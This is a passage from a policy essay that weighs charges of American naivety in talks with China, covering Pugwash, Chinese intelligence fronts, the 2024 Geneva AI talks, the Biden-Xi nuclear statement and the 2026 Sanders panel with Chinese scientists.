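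The staff had also objected to the conferences' first patron, Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist who openly sympathised with Soviet policy. The Federation of American Scientists reported that by 1959 the organisers were taking only secretarial help from him, and that they declined even that for the Moscow conference. Senate staff nevertheless returned to the subject in the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964). In 1995, the year Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize, the conservative group Eagle Forum was still pointing to Eaton's money in *Perpetuating Pugwash Brainwash*. Other critics claimed that American Pugwash was a puppet of the CIA. According to Rubinson, who considers that claim false, the group's members spent much more time discussing it than the charge about Moscow.

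Judging by Pugwash, a delegate to AI talks can follow instructions and still carry a useful argument home. Americans should therefore assume that their Chinese counterparts have instructions and will report on them, and should choose what to say accordingly. Persuading Beijing that a danger is real may be as valuable as persuading Moscow was, though an agreement that followed would be harder to monitor. The United States could check the main nuclear treaties with satellites and seismometers, but it has no comparable way to watch what a Chinese company does inside a data centre.

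### The China Reform Forum

Everyone at Pugwash knew that Topchiev was a senior Soviet figure. Alex Joske, an Australian researcher, describes a better-hidden operation in his 2022 book *Spies and Lies*. Western scholars knew the China Reform Forum as a think tank with ties to the Central Party School, which trains senior Chinese officials. Joske argues that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, used the forum as a front, and that some of those who hosted foreign visitors were undercover intelligence officers.

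The forum offered a glimpse of what Party leaders were thinking, which was what many China specialists wanted most. Its chairman, Zheng Bijian, became famous abroad for the idea of China's "peaceful rise". The RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close links to the Pentagon, held joint conferences with the forum. According to Joske, the purpose was to convince influential foreigners that a stronger China would threaten nobody and might liberalise its politics, so that their governments would not try to hold it back.

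Joske makes a stronger case about who the hosts were than about how much they achieved. Plenty of Americans who had never heard of the forum also expected trade to make China freer, and companies that wanted to do business there had their own reasons to encourage the idea. But the hidden connection mattered even if it changed few minds. A scholar who doesn't know he is talking to an intelligence officer has less reason to discount what he hears, and may mistake a planted message for a well-placed colleague's private opinion and pass it to Washington as inside knowledge.

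Some such connections are public. Hoover Institution's *Think Tanks* (2019) links two hosts of conferences and Track II dialogues, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations and the University of International Relations, to the Ministry of State Security. China specialists generally know this, but a computer scientist invited to his first meeting in Beijing may not, so it would be sensible for him to ask a specialist about the host before accepting. He need not refuse a host with intelligence connections, since it may also be an effective way to get a warning to the Chinese leadership.

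### Who gets a visa

Beijing can also influence a dialogue by controlling who takes part, without deceiving any of the participants. The Hoover chapter draws on interviews in 2018 with seventeen analysts, nearly all China specialists, at eleven American think tanks. Chinese institutions needed central government approval to host foreigners, and officials could vet the topics and participants. Chinese scholars could generally make only one foreign trip a year. Several of the analysts said that Fu Ying, then a senior official in China's legislature and one of the main organisers of US-China meetings, tended to work with Americans more favourable to Beijing's views and to exclude those with challenging ones.

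Only one of the seventeen reported that China had refused him a visa, though Hoover had heard of others who would not say so publicly. Milder pressure was more common. One scholar had to go to the embassy for an interview and believed the reason was a comment on Twitter. Visa agents told two analysts that their think tanks were on a blacklist. Many visas arrived the day before departure or on the morning of the trip, so invited speakers might not know until then whether they could go.

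Miles Yu of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in The Washington Times (2026) that scholars who depend on access have strong reasons to censor themselves, and that over time the most visible experts are often the ones Beijing considers safest. He adds that this doesn't necessarily make them agents of influence. He gives well-chosen examples of people who have faced restrictions or hostility, including the historian Frank Dikötter and the literary scholar Perry Link, but none of experts who changed their published views to keep their access.

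Yu's argument would have some force even if nobody censored themselves. If American specialists were evenly divided over whether Beijing is serious about AI safety, and China admitted mostly the optimists, the American delegation would be more optimistic than the profession as a whole, even if every member were honest. Anyone who took the delegation's opinion as that of the experts would be misled.

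The pressure is probably weaker on AI researchers than on China specialists, because a computer scientist can have a full career without ever visiting China. Meeting in neutral countries, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams do, also helps because the Americans don't need Chinese visas. But Beijing can still decide which Chinese participants may travel, and some universities and think tanks have withheld their scholars' passports. A neutral venue is thus much better at protecting Americans who criticize Beijing from exclusion than at protecting Chinese participants who do.

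Americans have some power to resist Chinese pressure over who takes part. When Foreign Minister Wang Yi was due to speak at a Washington think tank, the Chinese embassy demanded that the organisers disinvite several people, including a senior China scholar, but the organisers refused. In another case, an American delegation threatened to cancel its trip because one member might not get a visa, and China then issued the visa. These episodes suggest that organisers who want a mixed delegation should settle its membership first and then insist that everyone goes.

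### The Westinghouse reactor deal

The Westinghouse case involves technology rather than opinions. In 2006 China agreed to base its nuclear energy programme on the American company's AP1000 reactor. According to de la Bruyère and Picarsic in Force Distance Times, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from Westinghouse over the next decade, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. Part of this account is supported by charges that American prosecutors brought in 2014 against five Chinese military officers for hacking Westinghouse and other American organisations. The prosecutors alleged that one officer stole designs for the AP1000 plant's pipes in 2010, while Westinghouse was building reactors in China.

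But theft explains only part of what happened. Westinghouse had won the contract partly by agreeing to transfer the technology, and it handed over tens of thousands of documents. The terms also allowed its Chinese partners to develop larger reactors of their own. Westinghouse probably expected them to become competitors, since it had sold them much of the necessary knowledge. The deal may still have been a bad one, or the company may have thought that contracts for four reactors justified the transfer. Either way, the case is better evidence that sharing technology is dangerous than that American diplomats were gullible.

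The nearest parallel in AI is joint testing of each other's models, which could reveal methods that a company would rather keep secret. Organisers should take the Westinghouse case seriously, even if they reject it as an argument against talking at all.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

Hacking of this kind also led to the best available test of whether Beijing keeps its promises about digital technology. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies, which both countries continued. Xi made the promise under pressure, after the 2014 charges and weeks of reports that Washington was preparing sanctions.

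Early evidence conflicted. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported within a month that hackers linked to the Chinese government were still trying to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies. But in June 2016 FireEye, another security company, reported that successful intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years.

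The fall was remarkable, but it had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, American legal action and publicity about Chinese hacking had all contributed. Some of the fall may have been only apparent, because hackers got better at hiding as the work moved from military units to more skilful groups connected with the Ministry of State Security. The promise may have reinforced the decline, but it clearly did not cause all of it.

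The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the bounds of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two men they accused of working with the Ministry of State Security to steal business secrets from dozens of technology companies. By then relations had deteriorated badly and the two countries were in a trade war. On the most favourable reading, Beijing restrained its hackers for perhaps two years, while it suited Beijing to do so.

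This gives critics good reason to doubt that a Chinese promise on AI would last. It is less clear that Obama was deceived. He gave up little for the promise, except perhaps the sanctions he had been considering, and Washington gained a specific standard it could accuse China of breaking. It also helped that private companies could investigate break-ins and publish what they found, which nobody can do for the November 2024 statement on nuclear decisions. An AI agreement modelled on the 2015 promise would need a specific commitment, some way to detect violations, and penalties that Washington was willing to impose more than once.

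### Choosing the examples

All the Chinese cases that de la Bruyère and Picarsic cite are failures, so their conclusion that cooperation with the Communist Party has "consistently" failed is almost inevitable. They do not discuss the fall in hacking that FireEye reported, even to dispute its cause. Butler acknowledges that cooperation with Moscow had some success in limiting nuclear weapons, though he credits American force with making the Soviets comply.

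Defenders can be equally selective with the evidence. Kraft and Sachse observe that early accounts by people involved in Pugwash tended to present it as a remarkable bridge across the Cold War and to dwell on its successes. A reader who relied on those accounts would learn a lot about treaties but little about the instructions Soviet delegates brought with them.

Even someone who tried to be fair would find the record lopsided. Deceptions often come to light years later, when a former prisoner writes a memoir or an archive opens. Wallace took eight years to admit his mistake, and other Americans may never have found out that their hosts fooled them. Successful talks can be just as hard to spot, since nobody can observe a war that they helped prevent. A better test would count every dialogue of a similar kind over a fixed period, such as all unofficial US-China security meetings since 2000,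 including those that achieved nothing.

Analysts who spoke to the Hoover Institution described several long-running dialogues that had shrunk or stopped. In one, on global norms, the Chinese side had proposed the talks and then ended them abruptly, saying it saw no benefit in continuing. The Americans had been willing to carry on.

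## What happened at the 2024 Geneva talks, and what did critics say?

American and Chinese officials met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and they agreed on almost nothing. Some of the Americans were disappointed. But the sharpest accusations of naivety had come six months earlier, over a deal that the two presidents never signed.

### The 2023 summit and its critics

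The talks grew out of a summit between Biden and Xi at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Biden announced that the two militaries would resume contact, that China would act against fentanyl, and that experts from both governments would meet to discuss AI. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) pointed out that only AI was new to the US-China agenda.

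Before the summit, Business Insider had reported that the presidents would go much further and agree to limit AI in nuclear command systems and in autonomous weapons such as drones. Fox News asked several people for their reactions. Christopher Alexander, an analyst at Pioneer Development Group, said Biden had "just ceded a strategic advantage", because China lagged behind in AI. Samuel Mangold-Lenett, an editor at the conservative magazine The Federalist, thought it "foolish to believe China will honor any agreement" on AI and nuclear weapons, and cited China's emissions since it joined the Paris climate agreement.

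Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification work from 2002 to 2009, told The Washington Times (2023) that Beijing had luckily yet to "fully grasp the unilateral benefits of unverifiable and unverified arms control". She hoped an AI deal would not help it do so.

The deal did not happen. The Washington Times reported that Biden's team said only that the two leaders saw a need to address AI risks and wanted to improve safety. Critics continued to warn against a future deal. Gordon Chang of the Gatestone Institute told Fox News that any agreement would be unenforceable, because neither country would let the other monitor its military software. He also expected American companies to take a deal as proof that working with China was safe, and technology to flow as a result "from countries that have it to those that do not". In the same article, Nathan Picarsic, who later co-wrote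 the March 2024 essay against cooperation, said he did not think any deal with China made sense. He argued that Washington had no leverage inside the Chinese market and no way to police what happened there.

Some people who distrusted Beijing still wanted Biden to talk to it. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND thought the Chinese government was lying, and advised Biden to warn Xi "publicly and privately" against using AI to interfere in the 2024 election. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, pointed out that any promise Xi made to Biden would not bind later presidents. He wanted Congress to pass a law requiring human control over nuclear launches, whether or not China agreed to anything.

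Most members of Congress who attacked the summit focused on issues other than AI. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and his colleague Young Kim told Biden that this was no time "to appease authoritarian adversaries". Mike Gallagher and twelve other Republicans complained of "aimless, zombie-like engagement". Senator Jim Risch and 21 Republican colleagues, including Marco Rubio, later Trump's secretary of state, came closest to alleging naivety. They said Biden's team still thought it could change China, "a belief that is divorced from reality" (Office of Senator Jim Risch, *Risch, Colleagues*, 2023). They did not mention AI. Much of the other criticism concerned fentanyl, Taiwan and Americans detained in China.

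Before Biden's summit with Xi, McCaul and Kim had also said that Biden should not "preemptively remove any restrictions" for the sake of a meeting (the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Kim on Upcoming Biden-Xi Meeting*). Afterwards McCaul complained that Biden had done just that by taking a Chinese police forensics institute off the entity list, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist (the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on President Biden's Disappointing Meeting with Chairman Xi* (2023)). Washington had delisted the institute to get Beijing's help against fentanyl. Since the administration had relaxed a trade restriction in return for Chinese cooperation on drugs, it was reasonable to ask whether it would do the same for AI.

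### What American officials promised beforehand

On a press call on 10 May, before the Geneva talks, US officials said the talks would cover risk and safety and would not aim at any "particular deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They did not want a joint statement, and they ruled out technical collaboration or joint research on the most advanced AI. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) quotes one official as saying that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Those policies include the export controls on chips.

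One American official explained the decision to take part by telling reporters that Washington had a "long history of engaging with competitors" on safety, citing Cold War efforts to prevent nuclear war (Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*). The delegation planned to use the meeting to complain about Beijing's use of AI. Officials had consulted American allies beforehand and described the talks as "fundamentally different" from their much closer work with friendly governments. They would not say whether nuclear weapons would come up.

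This was a good defence against the charge of appeasement, but it gave the Chinese little reason to offer anything in return. It also made the meeting hard to judge, because officials had promised only an exchange of views, which almost any meeting would have provided.

Beijing could still gain something without an American concession. On the eve of the talks, *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* (Capelouto, 2024) quoted a Carnegie Endowment fellow who thought Beijing wanted to look like a responsible power ready to lead on international rules. A closed meeting with no joint statement can only have helped that image a little.

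### Seven hours in Geneva

The two governments published separate accounts of the talks. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024) is the American account. The Chinese Foreign Ministry published the other, which Geopolitechs translated.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
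| Agencies | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign Ministry; Ministry of Science and Technology; National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |
| Main complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
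| International rules | A global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | A global framework, with the United Nations in the leading role |

Each side sent about nine officials to the talks, according to The Japan Times (2024). Both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

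Watson called the discussion "candid and constructive", and diplomats usually say "candid" when there was disagreement. She did not explain what misuse she meant. Before the meeting, an official had complained that China was deploying AI in civilian and military settings in ways that harmed American and allied security, so the misuse probably included military use. The Chinese proposal for the United Nations was not neutral either, because it could sideline the United States, as AP noted. The two sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks, and they reaffirmed what their presidents had said at the summit. Neither government announced a second meeting in its account.

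### Why the two sides talked past each other

Four attendees gave a fuller account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes this to a mismatch between the Chinese, who were foreign policy experts, and the Americans, who were technical experts and wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail.

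Center, who led the American side with Chhabra, blamed China's "heavily ‘scripted’ approach to diplomacy", which he said did not suit a subject as new and changeable as AI. Other American veterans of the talks said it was hard to get Chinese participants who had authority to negotiate and would go beyond prepared points, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). The Americans also found it hard to know whom to negotiate with, because several Chinese agencies oversee AI.

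The contrast between American experts and Chinese diplomats is probably slightly overstated. China also sent people from its science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator, which all deal with AI directly. The American leaders, Chhabra and Center, came from the National Security Council and the State Department, but both worked on technology. Yang's job, by contrast, was relations with the United States and its neighbours, so he very likely raised the chip controls.

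Nearly everything known about the mood at the talks comes from Americans, some of whom had reason to blame the Chinese side. A Chinese participant might say that the Americans wanted to discuss hypothetical disasters and refused to discuss a policy that was already hurting Chinese companies.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offers a more sympathetic explanation in *Fears of an AI breakthrough*. He says the Chinese tend to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". He also thinks the most extreme risks seemed abstract to them because they were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human abilities across the board. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were really uninterested in such powerful AI or unaware of its dangers. He notes that leading Chinese developers have complained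 openly about their lack of computing power. Both accounts may be partly right, since Chinese engineers could have understood the danger well before the diplomats Beijing sent to Geneva did.

### Criticism at the time and in hindsight

Published attacks on the Geneva meeting itself are hard to find. Picarsic and de la Bruyère's essay appeared in March, before the meeting. Two weeks after it, Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official, said in the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024) that "it's not about the meeting". In her view, what mattered was whether America and its allies could innovate faster and set the rules. She was mildly sceptical but didn't accuse anyone of being fooled. Fox News, which had given critics a lot of space in November, carried a neutral Associated Press report, *First AI talks begin between Chinese and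 US envoys* (2024).

China hawks in Congress were busy with legislation. In the week before the talks, McCaul and John Moolenaar, the new chairman of the House China committee, introduced a bill with two Democrats to let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems themselves, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Bill to Stop Adversaries from Gaining Access* (2024). McCaul's committee had advanced it by the end of May, according to ICAS's *Trade ‘n Tech Dispatch* (2024). The hawks may have seen little point in attacking a meeting of mid-level officials who had promised to concede nothing. Harsher comments may have appeared on television or social media.

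Later critics mostly say that the talks achieved little, and much of this criticism comes from people who took part or who favour trying again. Singer writes that Geneva "failed to deliver meaningful progress", but argues for new talks. Jay Kimmel, a former diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or stumbled over unrelated disputes. Center was still doubtful in September 2026, when his views on that month's summit appeared in *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, 2026). Even Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that Geneva produced no "significant results", but says the two sides identified risks that needed more work.

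None of this shows that the Americans were naive. Their high hopes come closest. Beijing had been complaining about chip controls since 2022, and American diplomats knew that their Chinese counterparts work from instructions. If the delegation expected a free-ranging technical discussion, it misjudged those counterparts. But officials had told reporters only days earlier to expect very little. They may have hoped for more than they admitted, or they may have later remembered their hopes as higher than they were. Either way, China made no promise at Geneva that Washington could have relied on.

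Remler warns that Washington should have "clear-eyed expectations" for future talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* describes a pattern that worries American officials, in which Beijing says it is behind, asks for allowances, and gets a better deal. The article gives China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration as examples. In Geneva, the Chinese complained about the restrictions holding them back but left without a deal.

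### Did Washington loosen its export controls?

The Biden administration tightened export controls on China both before and after the Geneva talks. On 7 May 2024, a week before the meeting, the Commerce Department revoked licences that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips to Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment. On 2 December it restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, and of 24 types of chip-making equipment. It also blacklisted 140 more companies and other organisations, most of them Chinese. In January 2025, in its last days, the administration issued rules requiring licences to export advanced AI chips almost everywhere, partly to stop them from reaching China through other countries.

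That same month it blacklisted Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer that had signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul a week after the Geneva talks. The blacklisting would have discouraged anyone in Beijing who hoped that safety promises would earn Chinese companies gentler treatment. Singer says that "chips for safety", an exchange of looser controls for Chinese safety commitments, "was rejected in 2024", and the record supports this.

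McCaul and Kim's fear therefore did not come true for AI chips. It is harder to rule out that the administration delayed or weakened some new restriction to keep Beijing talking, because outsiders would not necessarily know. The December rules left out ChangXin Memory, a Chinese chipmaker that many hawks wanted on the list. But little remained of the AI dialogue by then, and press reports at the time attributed the omissions to lobbying by American equipment makers and negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands, not to the dialogue.

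### Why was there no second round?

Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, said at the time in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* that the "real verdict" would be whether the talks continued. By that standard the Geneva talks failed, at least until the two governments agreed to resume them in 2026.

The change of president explains much of the gap. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to pick up the dialogue but that "they didn't seem particularly interested in it". The change doesn't explain why no second meeting took place in the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration. The disagreement over what to discuss must have made another meeting less attractive, and the approaching election gave Beijing a reason to wait and see who would win. China has also long resisted negotiating with Washington in fields where it thinks it is behind,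 according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*.

Other disputes between the two countries also hindered the dialogue. A week after the talks, RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, warned that nobody could fully separate a dialogue on AI from the rest of the US-China relationship. In July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. It is unclear how much this affected the AI dialogue, but it cannot have made another round easier to arrange.

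The gap fits two explanations equally well. Beijing may never have been serious, as a critic could argue, or it may have had some interest in AI risk but seen nothing to gain from another meeting at which chips were not up for negotiation. Sullivan says that in private Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed to accept the need for cooperation, but with much less urgency than the Americans felt.

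### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made the one agreement on AI from this period when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

The commitment's wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although *Fears of an AI breakthrough* describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Either country could still use AI to detect an incoming attack, or to recommend targets to a leader who has a few minutes to decide and cannot check the recommendation. The presidents did not define "human control" or provide for inspections, and the statement is not a treaty. Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions* noted that Reuters found it unclear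 whether further talks or action would follow.

The United States also gave up almost nothing in the agreement, because the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons. Alexander's complaint that Biden was giving up a strategic advantage therefore does not fit the agreement Biden eventually made. Chang feared that Washington would give up using AI to aim conventional weapons, but the statement does not mention that use. DeSutter was right that nobody could verify such a promise, but an unverifiable promise does much less harm to a country that would have acted that way anyway. Mangold-Lenett's prediction that China would not honour an agreement remains untested.

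Washington may have gained a little more than the sentence itself. Sullivan points out that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China had to break with Moscow to agree to it. He helped negotiate the statement and naturally thinks it significant, but agreeing to it does seem to have been difficult for Beijing. Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, reports that the statement came after months of Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

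Some accounts credit the Geneva talks with a later agreement. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the May 2024 dialogue "produced" it. The shared concern about a computer-triggered war gives this some support, but the dates do not fit very well. Sullivan says the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it would have begun by about the time of the Woodside summit, six months before Geneva. According to Breaking Defense, China was already showing signs of being receptive in November 2023. Sullivan also treats the Geneva meeting as a separate achievement. The meeting may have helped officials on both sides see that they could agree on nuclear decisions, but there is no good evidence that they needed it to reach the same sentence.

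## What followed when Bernie Sanders hosted two Chinese scientists?

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public discussion in the US Capitol about the danger that AI could destroy humanity. Two of his four guests were Chinese scientists. Critics attacked him before the discussion began. Six weeks later, Senator Tom Cotton cited the event in a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on the American debate about data centres.

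### What the guests said

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, spoke alongside Sanders. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined by video from Beijing, where it was 7 a.m. on 30 April. The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and was streamed live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Most of the in-person audience were congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

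Both Chinese guests hold official posts. Xue chairs the expert committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry, and Zeng is a member. Sanders told the audience about both posts, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He also introduced Xue as a senior fellow at Brookings, but did not mention that Xue is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. The Carnegie Endowment describes Xue as an "important external adviser" to the council. Both men also help lead China's AI safety institute, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). They are scholars whom the government consults, but later accounts often mentioned only their scholarship or only their government ties. Cotton called them "Chinese government affiliates", while Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data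 Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* called them two professors.

Zeng said nobody had evidence that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, could be kept safe, or a practical way to do it. He said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported a statement on stopping it. He also doubted that anyone could ever prove an AI system completely safe. But he disagreed with Krueger, who thought human extinction was the most likely result. Zeng thought that AI learns its bad behaviour from human data, and that if people treated other species better, they might be able to teach it to be "super altruistic". He said he was not against powerful AI as such.

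Xue thought international efforts to manage the risks were fragmented and not effective enough. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, the speed of technical change, and geopolitics. When Sanders asked what China was doing, Xue described rules that the government issues quickly and revises often, with heavy punishment only for clear dangers to the public interest. He conceded that the approach had "weaknesses and problems here and there". He called the idea of a US-China AI race "inaccurate" and proposed "safe zones" in which scientists from both countries could develop common safety standards despite the rivalry. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones get access to AI.

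Much of what Xue said would have suited Beijing, but Zeng's position on superintelligence suits it less well, because that September Beijing rejected American calls for a slowdown.

The other two guests made the strongest demands for restraint. Krueger put the risk of catastrophe above 50 per cent if nobody acted, and said "we absolutely need to stop it". Tegmark wanted Washington to make AI companies meet safety standards before selling a product, as drug companies and sandwich shops must. Neither Xue nor Zeng mentioned American data centres or export controls.

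The case for cooperation did not depend on trusting China. Tegmark pointed out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not deeply trust each other but shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war. He thought the American and Chinese governments would both see that whoever built superintelligence first would merely be the first to lose control of it.

The transcript partly supports Sanders's critics. After Xue's favourable account of Chinese regulation, Sanders moved on to children and social media. He did not ask how well Beijing enforces its rules, or how it uses AI for surveillance and censorship. When Xue mentioned new regulations to ensure that online information is accurate and true, Sanders thanked him and turned to another guest. Leading Chinese developers publish few safety test results, so a viewer could easily have been left with too favourable an impression. Sanders had invited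 the two men to explain a danger, and he did not treat them as if they had to answer for their government's record.

### Who attacked Sanders, and for what

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who later led the administration's own talks with Beijing, posted his criticism before the event. He accused Sanders of asking "foreign nationals" to instruct Americans on AI regulation. He said the greater danger was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

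The first accusation does not fit the discussion very well, because Tegmark gave the most detailed advice on American regulation of any guest. The second reflects a real disagreement. If American and Chinese scientists develop standards together, as Xue proposed, the United States will not be setting them alone. According to Fox News, both Chinese guests have supported approaches that would give China more say in global AI rules. Someone who wants Washington to write those rules has reason to oppose Xue's proposal even if Xue is sincere.

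Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, made a similar complaint two days before the event, saying Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" in decisions about American technology. The panel had no power to make such decisions, but Harrigan may have worried about what such invitations would lead to.

The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous "fantasy". According to Pekingnology, the board also wrote that the two Chinese academics had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. That slightly overstates what they said. Xue listed UN bodies among the efforts he considered fragmented, and Zeng recalled briefing the Security Council, but neither proposed putting the UN in charge.

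Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, made the most careful objection. He told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but thought they were overstated. He said Americans should ask about child safety, the effects on communities and lost jobs, but should not "partner with foreign adversaries" in those discussions. His objection is persuasive for those subjects, since Americans can protect their own children and workers without asking Beijing. It is weaker for the panel's main subject, because American rules alone will not contain an AI system if a Chinese company loses control of it.

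Other critics attacked Sanders himself. Representative Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called him "a communist" and "a threat to national security" in an interview transcribed by the liberal blog Crooks and Liars (2026). As evidence, he said that Sanders had visited the Soviet Union during the Cold War and "embraces Chinese communism". Nothing in the transcript concerned what Xue or Zeng had said. Crawford's accusation carries more weight than a columnist's insult because people may assume that the head of an intelligence committee knows something they don't.

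The panel also drew the phrase "useful idiot", which is otherwise rare in published criticism of AI talks. The subtitle of Butler's newsletter column, *Bernie the Dupe*, called Sanders "China's useful AI idiot". Butler's comparison of Sanders with Henry Wallace is inexact, because Wallace vouched for the Soviet mines he toured and Sanders did not vouch for anything in China. They are more alike in that Wallace let his hosts, and Sanders his guests, describe a communist system without pressing them.

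Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute went further two weeks later, in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). He wrote that Sanders had "consistently served as a useful idiot to left-authoritarian regimes" and that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating", through Sanders, a campaign against American data centres. Orchestration implies that somebody in Beijing arranged what Sanders did, which calling him a useful idiot does not. Rosen's only evidence for such an arrangement was the panel itself.

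Some readers wanted a harsher verdict. One commented under the column by Butler that Sanders was "a traitor not a dupe".

### How Sanders replied

Sanders argued that scientists could meet if Trump and Xi could. He also told Semafor and other reporters on the day of the event that competition with China did not rule out cooperation to make AI safe. The next day he wrote that he did not understand how anyone could ignore the warnings of leading AI scientists, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).

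Critics could answer the comparison with Trump by saying that a president negotiates with a rival for the country, while Sanders, a senator who opposes the president's AI policy, was giving Chinese experts an audience for views that might help his own side. Sanders did not really address that difference.

When the White House confirmed that AI would be on the summit agenda, Sanders treated it as support for his position. In his office's 11 May statement, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he urged Trump and Xi to let top scientists "share technical information" and agree on red lines for dangerous AI behaviour. This proposal is more open to objection than the panel, where four professors talked about extinction in public and gave away no secrets. An exchange of technical information might reveal some unless somebody decides carefully what it should include.

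### The guests and the data centres

Many of the attacks criticised Sanders both for inviting Chinese experts and for wanting to stop the construction of AI data centres.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced their moratorium bill on 25 March, a month before the panel. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed broader rules. Sanders's office said it would "slow down the development of AI", according to Fox News. In March, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the moratorium "idiocy" that would give China an edge. Fox included his remark in its article about the Chinese guests, though he had made it before the panel. Another Democrat, John Fetterman, called the moratorium "China First". The bipartisan criticism that conservatives liked to cite was therefore about data centres, whereas Sobolik and Harrigan objected to the guests.

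The Townhall column that accused Sanders of "AI surrender" shows how easily criticism of the panel can merge with criticism of the moratorium. Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to Trump, applied the word "surrender" to the invitation in the headline, but in the text he applied it to "blanket opposition to data center growth". He wrote that the panel and the moratorium together might make one wonder "whose side he's really on". Neither would be much evidence of disloyalty by itself. Plenty of Americans oppose data centres because of their electricity bills, and plenty of others who talk to Chinese scientists want to build as fast as possible.

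The panel is still logically connected to the moratorium. Warner objects that under a moratorium China would keep building while America stopped. Sanders needs an answer to this, and the most obvious one is an international agreement under which China stops too. The panel was a small step towards making that seem possible. A critic could reasonably say that Sanders introduced a moratorium for America before there was any sign that China would agree to one. That criticism is about timing, and it would apply just as much if he had never met anyone from China.

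### The Bitcoin Policy Institute report

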